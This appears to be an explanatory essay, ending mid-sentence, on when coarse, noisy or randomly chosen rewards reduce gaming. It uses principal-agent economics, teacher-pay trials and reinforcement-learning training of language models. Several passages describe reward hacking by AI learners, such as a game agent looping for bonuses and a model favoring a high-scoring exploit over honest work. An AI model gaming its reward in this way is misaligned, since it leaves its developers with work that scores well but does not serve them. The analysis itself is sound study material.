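# When coarse or noisy rewards improve an agent's behavior

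## What a less precise reward is, and why it should normally do harm

In economics, a principal sets a reward and an agent responds to it. An employer and a salesperson are one example, and an engineer and the language model she trains are another. The principal's true objective is what she wants, which she usually cannot measure in full. So she rewards something she can measure, the proxy reward, and relies on the two rising and falling together. Gaming, which machine-learning papers call reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective.

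In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) describes how the American bank Wells Fargo pushed its branch managers hard to sell extra products to existing customers and measured them daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. A trained program can do much the same without any intent to cheat. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. They define a policy as a rule that maps each situation to a distribution over actions, and call a proxy hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

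When an agent games a measure, the natural response is to improve the measure. One could instead make it less precise on purpose, or optimize it less strongly. Standard theory gives little reason to expect this to work. The argument against it is worth examining carefully, because any case where it does work must violate one of the argument's assumptions.

### Four kinds of imprecision

A coarse reward has few levels, so different performances can receive the same score. For example, a letter-grade scale may always give a B to both an 81 and an 88. A noisy reward has a random component that the agent cannot predict, so the same work can earn different amounts on different days.

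In an opaque scheme, the agent does not know the scoring weights or criteria when it acts. The score may still be exact, and the principal may publish the full formula afterward. In mild optimization, the agent chooses actions that score well on the proxy without seeking the highest score. This changes neither the score nor what the agent knows about it.

These changes overlap in practice, which is one reason people confuse them. If a principal tosses a coin at the end of the year to decide which of two exact measurements to pay for, the scheme is opaque, but it feels noisy to the agent. However, coarseness and noise remove information about what the agent did, while opacity removes information about what the agent will earn for doing it. Mild optimization removes no information, so the theory in the next part does not apply to it.

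### Why information should not hurt

The general argument against discarding information comes from the statistician David Blackwell. In his terms, an experiment is any signal whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. One experiment is a garbling of another if a person who saw only the original signal could produce the garbled one from it, by merging values or adding random noise. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave the general form of a theorem he had proved two years earlier: one experiment is a garbling of another exactly when every decision maker, whatever her options and payoffs, can do at least as well with the original. It is easy to see why a garbling can't be more useful than the original, since anyone with the original signal can garble it herself and then choose as she would have with the garbled one.

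QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* combines coarseness and noise in a small example with two states and three signals. The signals have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. If a coin toss replaces each middle signal with one of the other two, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25 in the first state, and 0.25 and 0.75 in the second.

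Blackwell's ordering guarantees that a garbled signal is never better than the original, but whether it is worse, and by how much, depends on the decision. Suppose the two states are equally likely. Someone who only has to guess the state is right 75% of the time either way, so the garbling does her no harm. But suppose she gains 1 for a correct bet, loses 2 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. She averages 0.4 with three signals, because she declines when the middle one appears, and 0.25 with two.

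A principal is trying to control an action and has no unknown state to guess. In the basic model she can predict the action, because she knows the agent's preferences and chose the contract herself. Holmström points out that the best contract still has the form of a statistical inference. It pays a bonus for results more likely under high effort than under low effort, and penalizes results more likely under low effort.

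The informativeness principle makes this precise. An additional signal improves the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the existing measures do not. Holmström (1979) established the principle in *Moral hazard and observability*, and Steven Shavell did so independently.

The "only if" half rules out adding noise for its own sake. A lottery attached to someone's pay carries no information about what he did. A risk-averse agent, one who prefers a certain payment to a gamble with the same average, wants compensation for bearing it. The principal could replace the lottery with a sure payment that the agent likes equally well, and keep the difference. (Holmström's lecture notes a possible exception when the agent's taste for money and his dislike of effort do not simply add up.)

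Holmström showed that the "if" half holds even for a very noisy signal, provided the signal is free to obtain. The contract can put so little weight on it that the extra risk is negligible next to the gain in incentives. Coarsening a measure is therefore harmless only when the discarded detail carried no information about the action. For example, if a driver's care affects whether he crashes but not how bad the crash is, a risk-neutral insurer should charge a flat deductible and ignore the size of the damage.

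*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result on hidden actions, although Holmström's proof relies on a shortcut that replaces the agent's full choice problem with a first-order condition. Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, avoids this shortcut and connects the principle to Blackwell. If the agent is risk-averse and the principal is risk-neutral, the principal can use the original measure to induce any behavior she could induce with a garbled one, at an expected payment no higher.

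### What noise costs in a simple contract

A one-task model puts numbers on the loss. The agent chooses an effort e, which costs him ce²/2. The principal sees output x = e + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ², and pays

w = α + βx.

Here α is a fixed wage and β is the weight on measured output. Under the usual assumptions (normal noise, and a particular form of risk aversion with strength r) the agent values his position at

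α + βe − ce²/2 − rβ²σ²/2.

The last term is the price of risk. He picks the effort at which one more unit costs him what it earns him, which gives e = β/c. The fixed wage only divides the proceeds between the two sides, so the best contract maximizes output minus the cost of effort minus the cost of risk. The answer is

β = 1/(1 + rcσ²),

and the surplus at that weight is β/(2c).

When r = c = 1 and the measure is perfect, the best weight β is 1, effort is 1 and the surplus is 0.5. Raising σ² to 1 lowers both the best weight and effort to 0.5. The agent then bears an effort cost of 0.125 and a risk cost of 0.125, which leaves a surplus of 0.25, half the original. If the principal kept the weight at 1, the risk cost would reduce the surplus to zero.

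The principal can reduce excessive pressure on the measure by lowering the weight β directly, without exposing the agent to the risk that noise adds. Noise also reduces the pressure, because in this formula the best weight falls as noise rises. Anyone who argues for a noisier measure therefore has to show that it does something a smaller weight could not.

A less precise reward can itself cause gaming. Holmström describes a salesperson who earns a fixed bonus for passing a monthly target. If she is far short of the target near the end of the month, or already past it, she does best to push sales into the next month. Under a linear contract, every sale earns her the same amount, so she has no reason to delay any.

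Noise, by contrast, does harm only because the agent is risk-averse. If the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0), the best weight is 1 however noisy the measure is. The principal can in effect sell the agent the job for a fixed fee and let him keep the output. Harris and Raviv (1979) similarly concluded that a principal gains nothing by observing the action of a risk-neutral agent.

### A learner that maximizes expected reward

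Most theory of reinforcement learning treats the learner as risk-neutral in just this sense. Skalse and colleagues, following standard practice, define the value of a policy as the expected sum of its (discounted) rewards. If each reward r comes with an independent noise term η of mean zero, then

E[r + η] = E[r].

Every policy keeps its value, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, and if the exploit ranked first before, it still does. Noise does change the number of samples the learner needs to discover the ranking.

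Language models mostly learn from rewards through policy gradients. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the model generates responses, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make some responses more likely and others less. The scorer may be a reward model, which is trained to give each response a numerical score, or a verifier, which marks each response as accepted or rejected. The size and direction of the adjustment for each response depend on its advantage, which is how much better it scored than a comparison value. Subtracting this value leaves the average adjustment unchanged and makes individual adjustments less erratic.

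Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the version that recurs most often in recent work, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

With four responses scoring 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group adds nothing to training, no matter how many of its responses were wrong. A coarse reward produces more of these ties.

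Many set-ups also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/λ). A larger λ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model and reduces the influence of the reward. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the penalty.

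Experiments broadly agree with the theory about noise. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and found that random errors, such as flipped verdicts, mostly slow learning, whereas wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger can stall learning or make it collapse. Errors that the model can trigger are not independent noise, because they raise the average reward of one kind of response, and a learner that maximizes average reward will find that kind of response.

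### One exploit under three rewards

Suppose a model has three options. Honest work scores 0.8 and has a true value of 0.8, an exploit scores 1.0 but has a true value of 0.2, and a poor attempt scores 0.2 and has a true value of 0.2.

Adding zero-mean noise to the reward only delays the learner in coming to favor the exploit, which still scores 0.2 higher on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the learner needs about 200 samples of each response before that gap is two standard errors above zero.

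Rounding to the nearest 0.5 turns both the honest work's 0.8 and the exploit's 1.0 into 1.0, so they tie. An even coarser reward gives 1 to anything above 0.9 and 0 to anything below, so the exploit gets 1 and the honest work gets 0.

The table shows how each affects training. The advantages are for a GRPO group of two honest responses, one exploit and one poor attempt. The last column is for a learner with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1 whose reference model uses the exploit 1% of the time and otherwise responds honestly.

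| Reward | Honest work scores | Exploit scores | Advantage, honest work | Advantage, exploit | Exploit's final share with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.33 | +1.00 | 7% |
| Rounded to nearest 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | 1% |
| Cutoff at 0.9 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | 99.6% |

Rounding helps, but the benefit is rather fragile. A tie removes the incentive to exploit without adding one for honest work. The mix of the two then stays wherever the reference model or chance has put it, which is fine if the model rarely exploited to begin with. The tie also depends on where the rounding boundaries fall. If the honest work had scored 0.7, it would have rounded down to 0.5, and the exploit's lead would have grown from 0.3 to 0.5. Rounding also removes useful distinctions along with harmful ones, so honest work that improves from 0.8 to 0.95 earns no extra reward.

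Adding noise before rounding can even undo the rounding's effect on average. If the noise is spread evenly between −0.25 and +0.25, the honest work scores 1.0 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.8. The exploit still scores 1.0, so the original gap of 0.2 returns, and a learner with enough samples will detect it.

Skalse and colleagues give reasons to doubt that coarsening can be made safe in general. In one of their examples, a robot cleans three rooms whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, while the proxy counts every room as 1. This proxy is unhackable, meaning that whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the true values never rank them the other way. If the third room is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy fails, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the third alone (worth 3). They also proved that if the agent may choose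 any policy, including those that randomize, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or when one of the two rewards values every policy equally. They acknowledge that this standard is demanding, since a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. But the result does mean that when a coarse reward works, it works because of the particular policies the agent is likely to find.

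### Which assumptions have to fail

The case against imprecision first assumes that the proxy matches the objective. In the one-task contract, the agent can raise measured output only by working, so the measure gives information about his work. If he can also raise it by manipulation, an exact measure may track the wrong thing. Holmström finds that in contracts with several tasks, even a perfectly accurate measure can deserve little or no weight. Imprecision might help in such cases, but this finding alone doesn't justify it, because the contract could give the measure less weight instead. Coarseness is justified if it blurs the particular difference that the exploit relies on, as the rounding did above.

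The case also assumes that the principal can commit to ignoring extra information, since that is why having it does no harm. A manager who receives exact weekly figures may promise to judge staff only on the whole year, then react to one bad week. Staff who expect this will try to make each week look good. The manager can't break the promise in this way if she never receives the weekly figures.

The basic model also assumes that the agent knows nothing the principal doesn't, apart from his own effort. They share the same beliefs when they sign the contract, and the principal knows the agent's preferences. The salesperson near her monthly target breaks this assumption, because she can see how the month is going and adjust. Agents often know far more than principals about which shortcuts exist, and hiding the criteria can reduce that advantage.

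Noise is neutral for the learner only because the learner responds only to averages. A risk-averse person also responds to risk. His dislike of risk only does harm in a job with one task, but in a job with several it might change what he chooses to do, if some ways of working are safer than others under an uncertain reward scheme. Actual training algorithms don't purely maximize the average either. GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group, so noise affects the size of every update.

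Noise leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only when data is unlimited. With limited data, part of any exact score is due to chance, such as which questions were on the test or which phrases a reward model happened to overrate. An agent that sees many exact scores can fit its behavior to these accidents. Rounding the scores gives it less to fit but also hides some real improvements, so whether rounding helps depends on how large the real improvements are compared with the accidents.

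## Paying teachers by test scores

A school that pays teachers by their students' test scores uses a proxy reward. The scores give information about part of the job, such as teaching arithmetic, but very little about the rest, such as encouraging curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this case to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer has a good measure of output. Supporters of test-based pay expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to teach the narrow skills on the exam instead of creative thinking and writing, so they argued for a fixed wage. The one-task contract can't represent this dispute because its agent chooses only how hard to work.

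### When one kind of teaching crowds out another

Suppose a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, e₁, and into higher-order thinking, e₂. The school sees a test score x = e₁ + noise and pays α + βx, as before. Nobody can measure e₂, but the teacher puts some effort into higher-order thinking anyway because he likes teaching it.

The effect of the bonus depends on how the two efforts interact in the teacher's own costs. They are substitutes if more time on basic skills makes higher-order teaching more costly for him, for example because he has fewer hours left. They are complements if it makes higher-order teaching easier. When the test is perfectly accurate, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best weight reduces to

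β = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of basic-skills effort and of higher-order teaching, respectively. C₁₂ is how much a unit of basic-skills effort raises the marginal cost of higher-order teaching, and C₂₂ is how much a unit of higher-order teaching raises that same marginal cost. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much higher-order teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic-skills effort.

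For example, let B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2. If each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces a quarter of a unit of the other kind, the best weight is 0.5. If it displaces half a unit, the best weight is zero, even though the test is perfect. If it displaces more than half a unit, the formula gives a negative weight, but a teacher can lower students' scores without effort, so the school would do better to pay a fixed wage. If the efforts are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the best weight is above 1.

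The result is most extreme when a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how he divides them. On a fixed wage, he will divide them however the school asks. Any bonus for scores, however small, gives him a reason to spend all his hours on the test. If higher-order teaching is essential, the school should pay no bonus, even to a teacher who doesn't mind risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this last result for a building contractor. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. They suggest this is why home-remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

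A school has other options besides a weak bonus. If it has a rough measure of higher-order teaching, it can pay for that as well as for test scores. If the teacher's hours are interchangeable, though, the two weights must be equal, and Holmström points out that both must then be low, because the rough measure exposes the teacher to risk. He also describes splitting the job between one teacher who covers the tested skills for a strong bonus and another who covers the rest and isn't accountable for the scores. *The Value of Non Value Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) proposes choosing a different agent. A manager who already cares more than the investors do about a poorly measured goal, such as a company's social impact, is less likely to neglect it when his pay depends strongly on profits.

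### What happened when schools tried it

The best-known failures involve cheating. Holmström cites Atlanta, where an investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. However, he considers teaching to the test a bigger problem than cheating. We also can't learn from a scandal what the same teachers would have done on a fixed wage, which requires a randomized trial.

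Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 primary schools in rural Kenya. Half of them joined a two-year program that gave teachers prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their school scored well or improved a lot on district exams. In the second year, students in those schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the exams, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. They did no better on exams that didn't count toward the prizes. Teachers were absent as often as before and assigned no more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions, which is close to what opponents of test-based pay had predicted.

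In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) compared 200 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh that paid teachers for improvements in math and language scores with 100 that did not. After two years, students in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in math and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count toward the bonuses.

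The Indian result is evidence against strong crowding out, at least between school subjects. The teachers may have done more of everything, or children who read better may also learn more science. The result is weaker evidence about curiosity, which neither trial measured. The trials differed in country, exam and bonus formula, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The exam is a plausible candidate, because teachers have little opportunity to game a test if they can raise scores only by teaching well. The Indian tests included unfamiliar questions meant to check understanding, and students in the bonus schools did better on those too.

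### A lower weight reduces good work and gaming together

In the models so far, a bonus does harm by drawing effort away from useful work. Gaming can also do harm just by wasting effort. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts that reward something other than the principal's objective generally fall short of the ideal outcome, even when the agent is risk-neutral. Later work put this result in geometric form, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives it for two actions.

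Let the true value of the agent's efforts be

f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂,

and let their measured value be

g·e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂.

The efforts cost him (e₁² + e₂²)/2, so this version leaves out any competition between them. If the weight on measured value is β, he chooses, by the same reasoning as in the one-task contract,

e₁ = βg₁ and e₂ = βg₂.

Substituting these into true value minus cost gives a surplus of

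β(f·g) − β²|g|²/2,

where |g|² = g₁² + g₂². The weight that maximizes this is

β = f·g/|g|².

Suppose f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 3). Only the first effort, real teaching, has value. A unit of it raises the score by 1, and a unit of coaching in exam tricks raises the score by 3. Then f·g = 1 and |g|² = 10, so the best weight is f·g/|g|² = 0.1.

| Weight β | Real teaching | Coaching in tricks | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
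|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the school could dictate the teacher's efforts, it would ask for one unit of teaching and no coaching, and the surplus would be 0.5. The best bonus produces a tenth of that surplus. In general, this fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, and the angle here is about 72 degrees.

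The ratio of real teaching to coaching is 1:3 at every positive weight, so lowering the weight reduces both in the same proportion. To change the ratio, the school has to change g. If it rewrote the exam so that a unit of coaching raised the score by only 1, the best weight would rise to 0.5 and the surplus to 0.25, five times as much as before. The school could also change the rule that turns scores into pay, for instance by using a pass mark or by choosing at random which of two tasks to reward.

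Adding zero-mean noise to the scores does not change g, so a risk-neutral teacher would divide his effort as before.

Gibbons also uses the model to show that a measure should be judged by which actions a bonus based on it encourages, rather than by the common standard of how closely it correlates with true value. Test scores and real learning might correlate closely just because both depend on students' home lives, and a bonus based on the scores could still lead teachers mostly to coach students for the test.

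### Why blur a measure instead of lowering its weight

On this analysis, a school that worries about gaming should lower the weight on scores or write a better exam, while keeping the scores exact. The argument changes if the school doesn't control the weight. It can set this year's bonus to zero, but it can't control what other schools will conclude from a teacher's published scores. It may not even be able to control its own conclusions when it next decides on promotions.

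Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, study agents who work in order to influence the market's assessment of their future productivity. The simplest model of this kind starts with a teacher whose ability, θ, is unknown to everyone, including him. Ability varies across teachers with variance v. Every school sees his score,

x = θ + g·e + noise,

where the noise has variance σ².

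The schools can't see how much effort he made, but they can work out how much a teacher in his position would choose to make, and subtract its effect from the score. The remainder is a noisy sign of his ability. If ability and noise are both normally distributed, each extra point on the score raises the schools' estimate of his ability by

k = v/(v + σ²).

The following year the schools compete to hire him and pay him what they think his ability is worth. An extra point this year therefore raises his pay next year by k, so he chooses e₁ = kg₁ and e₂ = kg₂. The schools expect this, so his coaching doesn't fool them. But if he stopped, they would still subtract the usual amount from his lower score and conclude that he is less able.

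Here k does the same job as β, but no one chose it. If the scores are exact, k is 1, and with the earlier values of f and g the surplus is −4. Reducing k means making the scores less informative about ability. Noise with nine times the variance of ability brings k down to 0.1 and the surplus up to 0.05, which is the most that any weight could achieve. A lower bonus couldn't have done this, because there was no bonus to lower. (The school could in principle offer a negative one to offset the career reward, but it would then be paying teachers for poor results.)

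The noise has to be roughly the right size. When its variance is 99 times the variance of ability, k is 0.01 and the surplus falls back to about 0.01, so more precise scores would help. This fits the general finding of Dewatripont and colleagues that better information can either strengthen or weaken career incentives. Even the ideal amount of noise doesn't change the 1:3 ratio. It also makes it harder for schools to identify their good teachers, a drawback that the surplus figures don't include.

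Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) identified another reason to avoid information. When a principal can learn about an agent's performance more easily, she may find it harder to commit to a threat, which may weaken his incentives.

Suppose a new teacher has an even chance of being suited to the job, and neither he nor the head teacher knows whether he is. His students do well only if he is suited and works hard. Working hard lowers his payoff by 3, and keeping the job raises it by 10. The head teacher wants to keep a suited teacher and replace an unsuited one.

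If she sees only the results, she will dismiss the teacher after a bad year, because she expects him to have worked hard and concludes that he is unsuited to the job. Hard work raises his chance of keeping the job from zero to one half, which is worth 5 to him, so he works hard. If she can also sit in on lessons and learn whether he is suited, she will keep a suited teacher even after a bad year, since a replacement might be worse. His effort then no longer affects whether he keeps the job, so he stops working hard.

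The head benefits here from not knowing the teacher's ability, but she still needs accurate results, because less precise ones would weaken her threat. The commitment argument therefore supports withholding particular information, but it can't justify imprecision in general. The example also leaves out gaming. The teacher works harder because the head doesn't know his ability, and if he could also coach students in exam tricks, he might do more of that too.

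Precise measures can also make an employer's promises less credible. Many employers pay a discretionary bonus for good work that no formula captures, and employees trust them to pay it because breaking the promise would damage the relationship. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) showed that if the objective measures are close enough to perfect, this trust isn't reasonable, because the employer can break its promise and do well enough by relying on the formula. But they also found cases in which a more accurate formula makes the relationship more valuable, which gives the employer more reason to keep its promise.

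Some ratings are coarse because finer ones cost more, not because of gaming or commitment. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, suppose that a firm pays more to process performance data into more informative ratings. A call center that rates conversations only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory may just be saving money. On this account, ratings should become finer as processing gets cheaper, whether or not employees are gaming them.

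### The same arguments applied to AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract, which leaves some situations uncovered because its writers couldn't foresee or specify them all. Designers of a self-driving car can easily reward a quick arrival but can't reliably reward making room for other drivers. They may therefore need to reward speed less than they could, by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which a principal who stays uninformed is less likely to overrule the agent, who then has more reason to learn about his environment. They consider applying this model to AI more speculative because the application concerns systems that act strategically toward their designers. The commitment argument has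 less force in ordinary training, where an engineer can usually lower the weight on a score.

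## Paying for one of two tasks, chosen at random

Lowering the weight of test scores in a teacher's pay reduces his real teaching and his coaching in exam tricks by the same proportion. A school that wants a different mix has to change what it pays for. For example, it can measure two parts of the job and toss a coin at the end of the year to decide which one counts toward pay.

The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) quote him in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, applied similar reasoning to England's National Health Service, whose organizations received yearly star ratings based on targets. For the first two years, managers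 knew the government's priorities but not exactly how it would assess them. In the third year, a new regulator published the list of targets during the year, and some people wanted the full formula before the year began. Bevan and Hood compared releasing the formula in advance to marking every speed camera with its operating hours and trigger speed.

They proposed making the weights unpredictable instead. Their example is a Soviet nail factory, probably apocryphal, that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. Its manager would have had a harder choice if he hadn't known whether the planners would look at tonnage or the number of nails. But his choice would have depended on his attitude to risk. Suppose enormous nails score 100 on tonnage and 0 on number, while ordinary nails score 45 on both. At even odds, enormous nails average 50, so a manager who cares only about his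 average score keeps making them, while a cautious manager makes ordinary nails for the certain 45.

Ederer and colleagues also discuss American law schools, which *U.S. News* ranked by a published formula: 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' jobs and 15% for resources. Some schools cut their full-time enrollment to raise their median admission scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates. The schools knew better than the magazine which figures were easy to raise, and this advantage is central to Ederer and colleagues' model.

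### Why published weights can't balance both types

Consider a teacher who teaches math and reading, with a separate test for each. Each score equals his effort on that subject plus a random error with variance σ². Half of all teachers find math easier and half find reading easier, and only the teacher knows which type he is. If e₁ is his effort on the easier subject and e₂ his effort on the harder one, his efforts cost him

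(e₁ + λe₂)²/2.

Here λ measures how much harder the second subject is for him. At λ = 1.2, a unit of effort on it costs as much as 1.2 units on the easier one. The school wants balance, and as long as e₁ is the larger effort, its benefit is

(e₁ + δe₂)/(1 + δ).

With δ = 3, an extra unit of effort on the neglected subject is worth three times as much to the school as an extra unit on the favored one.

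In Ederer and colleagues' model, the teacher's pay must be linear in the two scores once the weights are settled. If the school announces equal weights, a teacher who finds math easier teaches only math, because effort on either subject earns the same pay. If the school knew his type, it could pay him λ times as much for reading as for math. He would then be indifferent between all divisions of his effort that he finds equally hard. Ederer and colleagues assume that he picks the one the school likes best, which favors published contracts.

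The school doesn't know the teacher's type, so it might offer a choice of two contracts. Contract A pays λ times as much for reading as for math and is meant for the teacher who finds math easier. Contract B pays λ times as much for math as for reading and is meant for the other type. But a teacher who finds math easier would rather have B, which pays him extra for the subject he already prefers. The school could raise the fixed wage in A to attract him, but the teacher who finds reading easier values A even more, so he would choose it too.

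No adjustment of the wages and weights solves this. Let V(math, A) be the value of contract A to a teacher who finds math easier, and so on. Since A pays more for reading, V(reading, A) is greater than V(math, A). Since B pays more for math, V(math, B) is greater than V(reading, B). If both types choose the contracts meant for them, then

V(math, A) ≥ V(math, B) > V(reading, B) ≥ V(reading, A) > V(math, A),

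which is impossible. A linear contract can induce a teacher to work on both subjects only if it pays exactly λ times as much for his harder one, so no menu of published linear contracts gets both types to do so. At best, the school gets balanced work from one type while the other earns extra for specializing.

This failure is just as severe when the types are nearly alike. Under published equal weights, a teacher with λ = 1.001 still drops his harder subject completely.

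### How a coin toss changes his choice

Now suppose the school commits to tossing a fair coin after the tests. The coin decides which subject gets a weight of β in the pay and which gets kβ, where k is between −1 and 1. If k = 0, the school pays for only one subject.

A teacher who neglects his harder subject now earns little if the coin favors it. Because he is risk-averse, an extra dollar is worth more to him in that case than when he has done well. With the form of risk aversion in the one-task contract, it is worth exp(rβ(e₁ − e₂)) times as much. (The errors in the two tests have the same variance, so they cancel out of this ratio.) He works on both subjects only if this ratio equals the ratio of their marginal costs, which is λ. So

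exp(rβ(e₁ − e₂)) = λ,

and the gap between his efforts is

e₁ − e₂ = ln λ/(rβ).

The gap is smaller when he is more risk-averse, when the stakes are higher, or when his two subjects are closer in difficulty. It shrinks smoothly to zero as λ approaches 1, whereas under published equal weights he specializes completely for any λ above 1.

The overall amount of effort follows from the same conditions. The marginal costs of the two efforts add up to (1 + λ)(e₁ + λe₂), and the marginal rewards add up to β, so

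e₁ + λe₂ = β/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1.2, r = 2 and β = 1, the gap is 0.182/2, or about 0.09, and e₁ + 1.2e₂ is about 0.455, which gives efforts of 0.26 and 0.17. The table compares this with a published contract that pays 0.5 for each subject, the same rate on average. The table assumes δ = 3 and tests without error. The school's net gain is what remains after it compensates the teacher for his effort and risk.

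| | Published weights of 0.5 | Coin toss, weight of 1 on one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on easier subject | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Effort on harder subject | 0 | 0.17 |
| Total effort | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| School's benefit | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Cost of effort | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| Cost of the toss's risk | 0 | 0.002 |
| School's net gain | 0 | 0.083 |

Total effort falls by about a sixth, but the school's benefit rises by half. The teacher also needs little compensation for the risk of the toss, because once he has balanced his efforts, the result changes his pay by only 0.09.

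The comparison overstates the toss's advantage, because paying 0.5 for each subject isn't the best published contract. With the same numbers, the formulas in Ederer and colleagues' paper give a net gain of about 0.049 for the best published menu. A school that knew each teacher's type could gain 0.103. The toss therefore recovers about three fifths of what the school loses by not knowing their types.

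Errors in the tests reduce this advantage. The toss puts the full weight on one test, while a published contract can spread it over two, so some of the errors cancel. If the errors are independent, their risk costs σ² under the toss and σ²/2 under the equal published weights. In the table, the best published menu already beats the toss at an error variance of 0.04.

The teacher also has to be risk-averse enough. In this example, if r is below about 0.40, he goes back to teaching only his easier subject. The school then has to pay him for bearing the risk of the toss without getting balanced teaching in return.

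### When the risk is worth it

The school can adjust how much the toss matters by changing k. If it sets k = −0.5 and doubles β to 2, it pays for each point in one subject and deducts half as much for each point in the other. The teacher's overall cost of effort stays the same, and his efforts in the two subjects become nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.20. But the cost of any errors in the tests is five times as high as with k = 0.

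Ederer and colleagues proved that a published contract always beats the toss when the school already knows which subject each teacher finds easier, or when teachers find both equally easy and the errors in the two tests aren't perfectly correlated. The same is true when the teacher isn't risk-averse enough to work on both subjects, or when δ is no larger than λ, which means that balance is worth no more to the school than the extra effort it takes from the teacher. In each case, some published contract requires as much effort from the teacher, exposes him to less risk and benefits the school at least as much.

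They also found three settings in which the toss does better than any published menu, provided that the school values balance enough. If the teacher only weakly prefers one subject, even a slight difference between the two sets of weights makes him balance his work, so the toss adds almost no risk. If he is very risk-averse and the tests are very accurate, he insures himself almost completely against the toss. And if the errors are small or nearly the same in both tests, spreading pay over both would have reduced risk very little, so the school can set k close to −1. In each of these limits, the school does almost as well as if it knew every teacher's type.

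Their numerical results suggest that the advantage extends beyond these extremes. With r = 4 and an error variance of 0.02, for example, the toss does better in a range of cases where λ is not too large and δ is large enough.

The scheme doesn't require much trust. If the school chooses its weights at the same time as the teacher chooses his efforts, instead of committing to a toss, the equilibrium is the same. The school could also choose between the two sets of weights after seeing the results, as in an earlier version of Ederer and colleagues' paper. This does at least as well, because a school that wants to save money will put the larger weight on the weaker subject, which gives the teacher another reason not to neglect either subject.

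Choosing at random which test score to pay for only balances a teacher's work between the things the school measures. If he can raise both scores by coaching students in exam tricks, he still has the same reasons to coach, and now he has to do it for two tests. He also has no new reason to encourage curiosity, which neither test measures.

### The published formula that does slightly better

Ederer and colleagues concede that their result depends on restricting pay to linear formulas. If the school could publish any formula, it could work out how much the teacher would value the toss at each pair of scores and pay him that amount instead. His incentives would be the same, and the school would no longer have to compensate him for the risk of the toss. This is the same general argument against noise as in the one-task contract, although here the lottery does some good.

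In the example with k = 0, the formula would be

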